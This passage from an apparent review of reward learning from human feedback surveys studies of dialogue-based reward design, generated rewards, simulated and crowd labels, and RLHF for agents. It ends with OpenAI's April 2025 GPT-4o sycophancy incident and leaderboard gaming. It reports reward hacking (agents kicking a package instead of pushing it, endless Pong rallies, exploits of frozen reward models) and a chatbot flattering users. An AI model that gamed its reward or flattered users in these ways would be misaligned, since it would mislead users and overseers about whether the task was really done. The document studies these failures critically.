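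Qian and colleagues also had 30 people rate videos of the agents from 1 to 5. For sticking to one kind of supply, the two-level agents averaged 4.76 and the other agents 2.42. For the chopping order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. Ordinary viewers could therefore see the difference, but the researchers had written the instructions. Nobody tested whether people could write adequate instructions themselves, and the non-experts in Rani and colleagues' study often described a step of the task when asked for its goal.

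### A dialogue about respect

The instruction "be respectful" could mean many things, whereas "avoid the stool" is fairly clear. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) presents a chat system that helps people work out what they mean by words like "respectful". In the main example, four agents each own one orchard in a six-by-six grid that contains apples and garbage. The user wants one agent to pick apples while respecting its neighbours.

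1. Software sorts more than 1,000 recorded trajectories into clusters and shows the user the most typical one from each.
2. The user explains in one to three sentences whether the agent acted respectfully.
3. A language model guesses which features the user is relying on, such as staying in one's own orchard, and suggests others, such as picking up garbage. The user responds and can then explain the first examples again.
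4. The language model judges new trajectories, and the user explains the one it is least certain about.

The uncertainty in the last step is

1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the uncertainty is 0.9. With 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.02.

The language model then uses the whole conversation to classify new trajectories as respectful or not. Because it reads entire trajectories, it can apply rules about order, such as clearing garbage before picking apples.

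Blair and colleagues tested the system with 21 people in the orchard and another nine in the Moral Machine, where a self-driving car can't avoid an accident and has to stay on course or swerve. After the dialogue, each person labelled 50 scenarios. The researchers used 20 of these for testing and the other 30 to train small neural networks for comparison.

| Accuracy in predicting a person's labels | Respect | Moral Machine |
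|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Dialogue without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on that person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The networks in the Moral Machine had a ready-made list of features. When they had to learn from images instead, the individual networks' accuracy fell to 67%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

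Reflection raised accuracy by 9 percentage points in the orchard (p = 0.002) and 12 in the Moral Machine (p = 0.05), but the reason is unclear. Both versions of the reward model came from the same conversation, but the version without reflection used less of what the person had said. People also labelled the test scenarios after reflecting, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The version without reflection therefore had to predict their later judgements from their earlier explanations. Labelling some scenarios both before and after the dialogue would show how much it changes people's standards.

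Blair and colleagues did not train agents on these reward models. A reward model with 68% accuracy is wrong in about a third of cases, and training an agent on it could steer the agent towards behaviour that the model wrongly rewards.

#### Is talking quicker than labelling?

In the orchard study, the dialogue took an average of 16 minutes, and labelling all 50 scenarios took 14. At that pace, 30 labels take about eight minutes, so the dialogue took about twice as long as 30 labels but gave better results. In the Moral Machine study, the dialogue took an average of 18 minutes, and labelling all 50 scenarios took 12. There, 30 labels, which take about seven minutes at that pace, produced a better reward model than the dialogue.

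Blair and colleagues call their method sample-efficient. It needs few examples (four in the orchard and six in the Moral Machine), but it isn't efficient with people's time. The language models named in the two papers are GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5, so current models might learn more from the same conversation.

#### How far people differed

Between them, participants used 12 different features to judge respect. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three people used seven features each. Some excused trespassing if the neighbour had trespassed first. Only one pair of participants used exactly the same features. On average, two people shared 36% of the features that either used, compared with 46% in the Moral Machine.

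Their labels also differed, with a Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.34 for respect and 0.46 for the Moral Machine. Blair and colleagues take this as evidence of real differences in values, and point out that the network trained on everyone's 630 labels did no better than guessing. But those labels came from 21 people judging the same small set of scenarios, so the training data contained little variety in behaviour. Nobody labelled the same scenario twice, so some of the disagreement could come from individuals labelling inconsistently.

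People's explanations are stronger evidence, because someone who excuses retaliation and someone who forbids all trespassing want different rewards. If both typed "be respectful", the language model could not tell them apart. Even a sentence that sounds precise can be ambiguous. Merker and colleagues' participants disagreed about what a request concerning distance to a laptop meant. People can quickly name what matters in words, but examples are often needed to establish what the words mean and how much each consideration counts.

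### Choosing among generated rewards

People can sometimes recognise the behaviour they want without being able to describe it. In *ICPL* (in-context preference learning), Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) therefore have a language model write six reward functions from a brief task description. Software trains an agent on each, and a person watches videos of the agents and picks the best and worst. The language model then receives the code for those two reward functions, with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes six new ones. After five rounds, the person chooses the best video overall.

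Picking the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and picking the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds and the final choice therefore take 5 × 9 + 4 = 49 comparisons.

Yu and colleagues ran most of their experiments with a simulated labeller that used the task's true score, then repeated five tasks with human volunteers. The table compares the results from both kinds of labeller with those from rewards written without any feedback and from PEBBLE, which trained a reward model on 15,000 simulated comparisons. Higher scores are better.

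| Task | PEBBLE | No feedback | Simulated choices | Human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Running ant | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Running humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow robot hand | 0.25 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro robot hand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

#### Results with simulated choices

Yu and colleagues report that their method reduces human effort at least 30-fold compared with methods such as PEBBLE. Even the rewards written without feedback beat PEBBLE on all five tasks, so much of this reduction comes from the language model's existing ability to write rewards. The preferences themselves account for the smaller improvement from the "no feedback" column to the "simulated choices" column.

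#### Results with people

Human choices gave higher scores than no feedback in every row, but the difference was only about 1% for the humanoid and the Allegro hand. Human choices produced two-thirds of the improvement that simulated choices did for the ant, and about a tenth for the humanoid. These comparisons are rough because only five volunteers worked on these tasks, each figure is the best of five runs, and the simulated experiments used GPT-4 while the human ones used GPT-4o.

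Video also makes some qualities hard to judge. One volunteer chose a humanoid with a speed score of 4.5 over one with 5.9, because the two ran in slightly different directions. This volunteer's later choices still rose to a score of 7.0. The researchers left out a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because viewers couldn't tell whether it was obeying. Participants also had to wait for new agents to train before each round, so one experiment lasted two to three days.

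A separate task, making a humanoid "jump like a real human", had no true score. In the first round, the volunteer rejected a robot that got off the ground by lifting one leg, and chose one that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. A simple measure of whether the robot left the ground would have favoured the rejected robot. By the fifth round, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before jumping. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred the final result to the best video produced without feedback. This comparison used only one pair of videos, so it doesn't show how often the method would win.

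### Splitting the instruction and inspecting the behaviour

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) replace the person watching the videos with a model that can interpret images. They compare their system, RDA, with Eureka, an earlier system by Ma and colleagues. Eureka also has a language model write and revise reward code, but gives the model only numerical feedback, such as the average value of each part of the reward.

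In one task, a humanoid has to walk to a package, stand behind it, stay in contact with it and push it to a goal. Agents trained on Eureka's rewards got the package to the goal 95% of the time, but by throwing or kicking it. They scored 0.29 out of 1 for following the instruction.

RDA works in a loop:

1. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, such as placing both hands on the package.
2. It writes four or eight candidate rewards, each with a component for every subtask, and software trains an agent on each.
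3. GPT-5 inspects images and reward values from each agent's behaviour, gives every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains the score.
4. The software keeps the reward with the highest average score. GPT-5 rewrites an unclear subtask if necessary, then revises the reward to fix the problems it found.

The loop runs five times. In the package task, an early agent pushed the package by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact, changed the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands, and multiplied the reward for forward motion by the contact score of the weaker hand. If the left hand scores 0.6 and the right 0.1, the agent now gets only a tenth of the reward for moving the package forward. Over the five rounds, the score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, although the agents were succeeding at the task early on.

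Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks and four HumanoidBench tasks.

| | Tabletop: follows instruction | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: follows instruction | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Benchmark's own reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

On the humanoid tasks, RDA's agents followed instructions better but succeeded less often. The visual inspection seems to matter most. Adding it to a version of Eureka raised the instruction-following score on two tasks from 0.35 to 0.82. Adding the subtasks raised it only to 0.84.

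### When another model is the judge

GPT-4.1 gave all the scores for following the instruction, and no people rated the videos. Lee and colleagues chose it as a judge instead of GPT-5 to reduce bias. The success rates come from the simulator, so they don't depend on GPT-4.1.

The basketball task gives reason for doubt because RDA's agents scored a perfect 1.00 for following the instruction but had a success rate of 0. Lee and colleagues observed that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the agent from learning to throw it into the basket. GPT-4.1 had instructions to give full marks only if the agent achieved every goal, so it probably missed the failure, unless the simulator's test of success was stricter than the written instruction. Without this task, RDA's average on the humanoid tasks falls from 0.70 to 0.60 and Eureka's from 0.47 to 0.46, reducing RDA's lead from 0.23 to 0.14.

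Asking GPT-4.1 four times about each video reduces random variation, but not errors it makes every time. RDA also selects rewards whose agents look good to GPT-5. If GPT-4.1 misses the same faults as GPT-5, this selection will inflate RDA's scores. Eureka's rewards had no such advantage, because no model inspected the agents' behaviour while Eureka revised the rewards.

The finding that an agent can succeed while violating its instruction is more certain than the size of RDA's improvement, because throwing a package is obviously different from pushing it. To check the improvement, researchers could ask people who don't know which system produced each video to rate the same videos. For the package task, the simulator could also measure how long both hands stay on the package.

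## Simulated feedback and crowdsourced labels

Training a neural reward model may take thousands of answers, more than the ten or twenty participants in a typical user study can give. Researchers who need that many either write a program that answers in place of a person or pay a crowd to label clips. The program is cheap and its answers are repeatable, but it can only apply the standard its author wrote down. Crowd workers can apply other standards, but researchers may then struggle to tell a different standard from a mistake.

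### How a program answers for a person

A simulated labeller has access to the ground-truth reward. To compare two clips, it adds up this reward over each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. If the totals are 12.4 and 12.3, it picks the first clip every time, even if no viewer could tell the two apart.

Simulated labels have none of the errors or inconsistencies that arise when people tire, misread a video or change their minds, and two simulated labellers with the same reward never disagree. The simulated labeller compares clips by partial return, so a reward model's assumption that people do the same is automatically correct in these experiments. The labels also can't reflect any preference that the ground-truth reward leaves out. Experiments with simulated labellers can therefore show how well a method recovers a known reward, but not whether anyone would want that reward.

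The program also has information that people lack. It can read positions directly from the simulator, so it would have detected that the robot hand only appeared to grip an object. When Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compared people with a program in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they removed the penalty for large joint forces from the standard rewards for their simulated robots, because those forces don't show up in a video.

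Real people do make mistakes, and researchers can allow for them in several ways. Christiano and colleagues' reward model assumes that 10% of answers are random:

P(first clip) = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05

If the first clip's return is 10 higher and β = 1, the plain Bradley–Terry model treats a preference for the second clip as almost impossible, so that answer adds about 10 to the loss. If the model allows for random answers, the same answer adds only about 3, so one careless click on an easy pair does much less damage.

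Another approach makes the simulated labeller unreliable by adding noise to the returns before it compares them. If the noise on each return has a standard deviation of 1, the labeller gets 24% of pairs wrong when the returns differ by 1, but only 0.2% when they differ by 4. Because the errors fall almost entirely on pairs with similar returns, they resemble the mistakes of a person who can't quite see which robot is faster, but not those of a person who has misunderstood the task.

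### Six types of simulated feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues extended the same idea beyond comparisons. They trained several expert agents on the ground-truth reward and saved copies at different stages of training, so that they could record both clumsy and skilled behaviour. Software then produced six types of feedback on these recordings.

| Type | How the software produces it |
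|---|---|
| Rating | Divides the range of returns into ten equal bands and gives the clip a score from 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Prefers the clip with the higher return and skips pairs that are nearly equal |
| Demonstration | Lets the experts act from a saved starting point and keeps the best attempt |
| Correction | Lets the experts redo a clip and keeps the new version only if its return is higher |
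| Description | Groups similar situations and actions, and gives each group its average reward |
| Descriptive preference | Compares two such groups by their average rewards |

The experiments covered ten environments: six simulated bodies that run, hop or swim, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. The researchers built five datasets per environment, each with 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps or, for descriptions, 10,000 groups. They trained a reward model on each type of feedback, then trained new agents on the resulting rewards.

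Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the best agents, though demonstrations did best for the swimmer. Other types of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons in many cases. In three environments, some types produced agents as good as the experts, but for the swimmer and a four-legged robot called Ant, all the learned rewards did much worse than the ground truth.

Descriptions were also the most robust to the noise that Metz and colleagues added, while the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons drifted further from the ground truth. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agents, especially those trained with corrections. The researchers suspect that noise kept the reward model from giving too much weight to pairs that were nearly the same.

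The success of descriptions is weak evidence about which kind of feedback to ask people for. The reward model receives 10,000 descriptions, each giving the average true reward for a particular kind of situation and action, whereas a rating gives it one number for 50 steps of behaviour. No person could put a number on thousands of combinations of joint angles and motor commands, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

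Different kinds of feedback also take different amounts of effort per answer. Contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study typically took four seconds per comparison, so 10,000 comparisons would take about 11 hours. Demonstrating 10,000 times how a humanoid should run would take far longer, if a person could do it at all.

Metz and colleagues also tried a labeller that judged clips by something close to regret. In the running tasks, its judgements nearly matched those based on partial return, because a steadily running robot has about the same expected future reward at the end of a clip as at the start. These tasks therefore can't show what happens when people judge by regret but the software assumes they judge by partial return.

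### Why correlation predicted performance poorly

Before training agents, Metz and colleagues measured how well each learned reward correlated with the ground truth on recordings they had set aside. The correlation predicted the agents' performance poorly. It was high for Ant, where the agents did badly, and lower for the humanoid, where some agents came close to the experts. Rewards learned from demonstrations had some of the lowest correlations and still trained good agents.

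A low correlation between two rewards can be harmless because different rewards can favour the same behaviour, as with potential-based shaping. For example, a reward learned from demonstrations might measure how closely a robot acts like an expert. This would be very different from a reward for speed, but it could still produce a fast robot.

A high correlation can mislead if a new agent behaves differently from the recordings, and Metz and colleagues point out that their learned rewards are well defined only near the recorded behaviour. Training can also fail. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations or directly test the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which ignores many of the harmless differences.

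### Combining types of feedback

If different types of feedback have different weaknesses, combining them might give a better reward. Metz and colleagues tried two simple ways to combine them. One averaged the predictions of all six reward models, and the other gave more weight to predictions with lower uncertainty. For example, if one model predicts a reward of 2 with an uncertainty of 1, and another predicts 5 with an uncertainty of 0.5, the second prediction counts double and the combined reward is 4.

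Combining all six feedback types matched the best single type for the running cheetah, but for a two-legged walker it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. Weighting the models by certainty helps only if they are uncertain where they are wrong, and the researchers suspect that theirs may not have been. In early tests, selected combinations did better than all six together, but how to select them is still an open question.

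### Teaching in several environments

Metz and colleagues used the same recordings for every type of feedback. The program by Larian and colleagues also chooses the environments. It assumes a teacher who knows the true reward and never makes a mistake, so each answer rules out some rewards completely.

Take the delivery robot that had to choose between a short route over four squares of dirt and two of lava and a detour across ten squares of dirt. If the teacher prefers the detour, then

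10 × (value of dirt) ≥ 4 × (value of dirt) + 2 × (value of lava)

With dirt at −1, lava must be worth −3 or less. No answer on a map without lava could establish this.

The teaching program lists all the constraints that answers in its training environments could provide. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new constraints until it has covered the list. It then picks answers within those environments in the same way.

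Larian and colleagues evaluated the method on 50 small grids and 50 mazes with lava, keeping a fifth of each for testing. Agents taught this way performed as well as possible in the unseen grids and almost as well as possible in the unseen mazes.

The number of environments needed depended on the type of feedback. With demonstrations, the program used about four grids or six mazes on average. With emergency stops, where the teacher halts the agent, it used about six grids or 12 mazes, because each stop gives information only about the path the agent was on.

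Emergency stops still beat comparisons in the mazes when the researchers instead spread the same number of questions evenly across the environments. The teacher tended to stop the agent just before it entered lava, and avoiding lava was the most important thing to learn. Two randomly chosen paths seldom differed in how much lava they touched, so comparing them taught less about it. The ranking of feedback types therefore depends on who chooses the questions.

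The method permanently removes every reward that contradicts an answer, so one wrong answer could eliminate the true reward. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human answers to future work.

### The first large experiments with people

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that comparisons by non-experts could train neural-network agents on fairly complex tasks. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal or say that they couldn't be compared, in which case the software discarded the pair. They usually answered in three to five seconds. Meanwhile, the agent kept learning from the latest version of the reward model, and its new behaviour supplied further clips.

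The researchers collected 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games, which took between 30 minutes and five hours per task. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, so there was already little to gain from asking fewer questions.

On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On most of the games, they did as well or slightly worse. There were exceptions in both directions:

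- Ant learned better from people, apparently because the researchers had asked them to prefer robots that were standing upright.
- In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars, which helped an agent that rarely managed to overtake by chance.
- In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, the agent never got past the first level with human labels. The clips may have been too short and confusing to judge.

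Each human result comes from a single training run, while each simulated result averages three or five. For two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback. Small differences between the human and simulated results are therefore weak evidence that either kind of feedback works better.

In the robot tasks, agents trained with 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better than agents trained directly on the true reward. Since the labels were generated from the true reward, the learned reward can't have described the task better. Christiano and colleagues think it was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

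Perfect labels did not prevent reward hacking either. When the researchers collected all the simulated labels at the start of training, some agents in the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

### When people's labels did worse

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison in nine games and added demonstrations by an expert player. Human labels beat simulated ones only in the shooting game Beamrider. They did about as well in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout (a brick-breaking game), Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a lot of exploration.

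Ibarz and colleagues give four possible reasons why an agent trained on human labels scores badly. The reward model may not fit the labels, the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward, the person may click on the wrong clip, or the person may want something other than a high score. Simulated labels produced sound reward models in most games, so the first reason is unlikely. The difference between human and simulated labels must then come from wrong clicks or different aims.

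Montezuma's Revenge seems to involve both. People marked a clip down when the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for this. Tests with deliberate errors in simulated labels also showed that learning in this game is unusually sensitive to mistakes. Counting the penalty for dying as an error is debatable, since most players want to avoid dying.

People also tried to help the agent by preferring clips in which it seemed to explore in a promising direction. The agent often learned to collect the reward for moving that way and got stuck repeating the same useless behaviour, like the boat that circled the green blocks. The same kind of help had worked in Enduro, so encouraging partial progress can either speed up learning or stall it.

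Ibarz and colleagues then froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three games, including Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' predicted reward kept rising while their actual scores collapsed. The same reward models had worked while they were being updated with new labels, because the labeller could mark down an exploit soon after it appeared.

### A hundred workers and a 98% agreement rate

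For Uni-RLHF, Yuan and colleagues collected roughly 2,000 comparisons per task from about 100 crowdworkers. To see how to get reliable labels, they first labelled 300 clips of a car turning left at a junction themselves, then had five workers label 100 clips each under three conditions. In the first, workers read only a description of the task. In the second, they also saw five examples with explanations, and in the third, their labels also had to pass the platform's accuracy filter. Agreement with the researchers' labels rose at each stage and reached 98% with the filter.

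Part of this increase is automatic, because the filter removes labels that disagree with the researchers. The instructions also left workers little to judge. Workers were told to prefer a car that reaches the finish line over one that doesn't, and a car that stays safe over one that crashes or leaves the road. If neither rule applied, they were to choose the faster car, unless the speeds were within 0.2 metres per second. Agreement of 98% shows that workers can apply these rules, but not that they share the researchers' idea of good driving. Yuan and colleagues measured agreement only for the left turn, so it could be lower on tasks with vaguer rules, such as judging whether a robot is "walking abnormally".

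### Crowd labels against other rewards

Yuan and colleagues trained agents on fixed recordings with three kinds of reward: the hand-written one, one learned from simulated labels based on it, and one learned from the crowd's labels. They suggest that people capture details and a broader view that simulated labellers miss. The driving results seem to support this at first. The table shows how often the car completed its task, with the standard deviation across three training runs.

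| Task | Crowd | Hand-written | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.55 ± 0.01 |
| Left turn | 0.70 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.03 | 0.52 ± 0.03 |
| Other cars cutting in | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.03 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Crowdsourced labels outperformed the hand-written reward overall, but only because of the left turn; the hand-written reward did better on the other two tasks. Compared with simulated labels, crowdsourced labels did much better on the left turn, somewhat better on the straight road, and about the same when other cars cut in.

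Simulated labels might go wrong at a junction, perhaps because they come from the hand-written reward, which adds points for distance travelled and deducts 40 for a collision. If it counts distance in metres, a car that drives 50 metres in a five-second clip and then crashes gets 50 − 40 = 10 before smaller terms, while a car that waits behind a stopped vehicle gets 0. The simulated labeller prefers the crash because the clip ends before the waiting car can move on and gain points for distance. The crowd workers had a rule that a car that crashes loses the comparison. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the car trained on crowd labels waits for the vehicle ahead, while the one trained on the hand-written reward runs into it.

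This can't be the whole explanation, because the hand-written reward did just as badly as the simulated labels on the left turn, although over a whole trip it should favour waiting. And if the rule about crashes made the difference, that rule came from the researchers, who had told the workers to apply it.

#### Atari scores

In all five Atari games, the average score was higher with crowd labels than with simulated ones. The spread in scores across the three runs makes this result less convincing.

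| Game | Crowd | Hand-written | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 64.5 ± 10.6 | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 |
| Breakout | 33.5 ± 10.8 | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 |
| Enduro | 191.5 ± 8.3 | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 18.6 ± 2.1 | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 |
| Q*bert | 11,302 ± 313 | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 |

In Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the difference between crowd and simulated labels is less than a third of its standard error, which is no evidence of a difference. In Q*bert, it is about 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive but not convincing with three runs. Only Breakout shows a clear gap, though the crowd's average there is less than half that of the hand-written reward, whose results varied enormously between runs.

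The gap in Breakout may come from ties. Many short clips contain no change in score, so a labeller that uses only the score has to rate them equal. A person can see that the paddle in one clip is about to hit the ball and the paddle in the other is about to miss it. Yuan and colleagues asked their workers to play each game for at least ten minutes first, which would help them notice such differences.

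But in Breakout, Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels did clearly worse than simulated ones. Human labels also gave poor results in Q*bert in 2017 but good ones in Yuan and colleagues' study. The studies used different instructions and learning algorithms, and only some let agents try out new behaviour, so these results don't show that either human or simulated labels are better in general.

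#### Robot tasks

The largest set of results covers 24 robot datasets. The next table gives the averages for the learning algorithm that Yuan and colleagues found most consistent, combined with a simple reward network. Scores again run from 0 (random behaviour) to 100 (expert behaviour).

| Tasks | Crowd | Hand-written | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, hopping and running | 73.3 | 81.6 | 73.7 |
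| Finding a way through mazes | 55.9 | 57.2 | 58.9 |
| Using a robot hand | 49.3 | 59.4 | 53.5 |

Simulated labels perform slightly better than crowdsourced labels in every row, and they still do with a more complex reward network. The gap for the robot hand comes almost entirely from one hammering dataset, where the result with crowdsourced labels was 91 ± 62. A spread that large over three runs suggests that one run failed.

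With the two other algorithms, crowd labels led to higher scores on some tasks and simulated labels on others, sometimes by a large margin. On one hopping dataset, the score was 53 with crowd labels and 2 with simulated labels. On one walking dataset, with a different algorithm and reward network, it was 26 with crowd labels and 86 with simulated labels. Across all 18 combinations of task group, algorithm and reward network, simulated labels had the higher average in 11 and crowd labels in 7.

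The three runs for each task also used the same set of crowd labels, as far as the paper describes, so the spreads show how much training varies but not how much the results would change with a different hundred workers.

#### What the score can't measure

Even if crowd labels had led to clearly higher scores on every robot task, that would not show that they came closer to what people want, because the scores come from the original hand-written reward. If the workers preferred a graceful walk to a fast one, and the agent learned to walk gracefully, its score would go down.

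A higher score under the original, hand-written reward means that the labels were a better training signal for that reward. With one algorithm, agents trained on the hand-written reward itself averaged 2 on the robot-hand tasks, while agents trained on either kind of label averaged about 40. The hand-written reward was harder for that algorithm to learn from, but it can't have misdescribed the task by the standard of a score that it defines.

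The driving results partly avoid this problem because success means finishing the trip rather than earning the hand-written reward. But finishing the trip was also the first criterion in the workers' instructions.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated agents with predefined rewards and that measuring human intentions remains an open problem. However, in one small test, five evaluators watched three clips of the walking robot trained on attribute feedback, each with a different setting for "humanness". All five correctly picked out the clip with the highest setting, and four picked out the lowest. This shows that the setting roughly controls how humanlike the robot's walk looks, but the test didn't include an agent trained on simulated labels.

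### Letting people judge the agents

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) used human judgement as the main test of their agents in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The agents act in a simulated house, where a person asks questions or gives instructions in ordinary language, such as putting a tissue roll on the bathtub. Nobody could program a reward for everything a person might ask.

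Raters watched one five-minute recording at a time and marked the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. For example, they would mark picking up a tissue roll as positive and dropping it on the floor as negative. Comparing two recordings would not have worked well, because they usually contain different requests in different rooms. The raters made about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 recordings, or about 14 per recording.

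To turn the marks into a reward, the software treats them as comparisons between two moments in the same recording. If only positive marks fall between the two moments, the later one counts as better, and if only negative marks do, the earlier one does. A network learns a value U for everything up to a given moment, using the Bradley–Terry model with U in place of the return.

The reward for each step is the change in U. If picking up the roll raises U from 0 to 1 and dropping it lowers U back to 0, an agent that repeatedly picks it up and drops it gains nothing. This removes the incentive to repeat an intermediate step, as long as the network's penalty for dropping the roll equals its reward for picking it up.

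The agents first learned by imitating people and then practised with the learned reward. Real-time practice with people would have taken too long, so the software replayed recorded instructions while the agent acted freely. The recorded person couldn't respond to the agent, for instance by answering a question about which roll to take.

Finally, people gave the agents live instructions and judged whether the agents succeeded. The agents succeeded 89% of the time, which was higher than the rate for agents trained by imitation alone and just over 90% of the rate for human players.

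Abramson and colleagues also trained agents on programmed rewards for six simple tasks, such as lifting an object or naming its colour. These agents did well on the six tasks when a program scored them, but poorly when people judged them on 162 situations taken from real interactions. The programmed scores alone would not have revealed this weakness. However, these agents had practised on a much narrower range of requests, so the comparison is not a clean test of human against programmed rewards. The researchers suspect that the narrower practice explains the poor results.

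The marks also have a weakness, because raters tend to notice what has just happened. An agent may have to take down a badly built tower before building a better one. If raters usually mark removing blocks as a mistake, the agent may learn to leave the bad tower standing.

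## Preferences collected from users of language-model agents

People who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's reply judge it by their own objectives. Most user studies can't observe these objectives because the researchers assign one in advance. But the company that collects the clicks has no ground-truth reward to compare them with, so it can't count how many are mistaken. A thumbs-up could mean that the reply was correct or only that it was pleasant to read.

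### From clicks to rewards and releases

Companies use this feedback to train models and to choose which version to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company did both for ChatGPT. In training, the model writes replies to a prompt, and software scores them with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely.

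The result depends on how much weight each signal gets. The account doesn't give OpenAI's weights, but a simple version of the calculation would be

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

Suppose a frank reply has a main score of 0.8 and a thumbs score of 0.5, while a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9. In a weighted average where the thumbs score has weight w = 0.2, the frank reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At w = 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. The ranking changes at w = 1/3, even though the main and thumbs scores stay the same.

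Before a release, OpenAI also runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company looks at their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. Choosing versions this way is optimisation too, because a company that tries many versions and keeps the most popular one moves its model towards whatever gets clicks, even if it doesn't train on them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

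On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt by Sunday 27 April. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

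OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account followed on 2 May. The GPT-4o update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies, so the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

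This explanation is plausible, but neither account includes an experiment that tests it. Training the same update without the thumbs signal would show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings rather than from the other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI's automated evaluations before the launch generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call.

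The A/B test was weak evidence because it partly relied on the same kind of feedback used to train the model. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will do well in a test that counts them. The testers' unease had a different source, so it could reveal something the ratings missed.

People usually rate a reply before they have acted on it, so they can't know whether encouragement to quit a job, for example, was good advice. Like a clip's partial return, the rating leaves out what happens later. OpenAI said it would revise its feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

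After the rollback, the company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It planned an optional trial phase for some releases and said it would announce even subtle updates.

Sycophancy has persisted since then. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 analysis by Anthropic of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These figures don't show whether user ratings caused the behaviour.

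### Public voting sites

Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, made votes public. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and converts the results into scores, usually on a scale where

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 17 points means winning about 52%.

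In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million Chatbot Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which has models on the site. They allege that the site let a few large companies test many versions of their models privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4.

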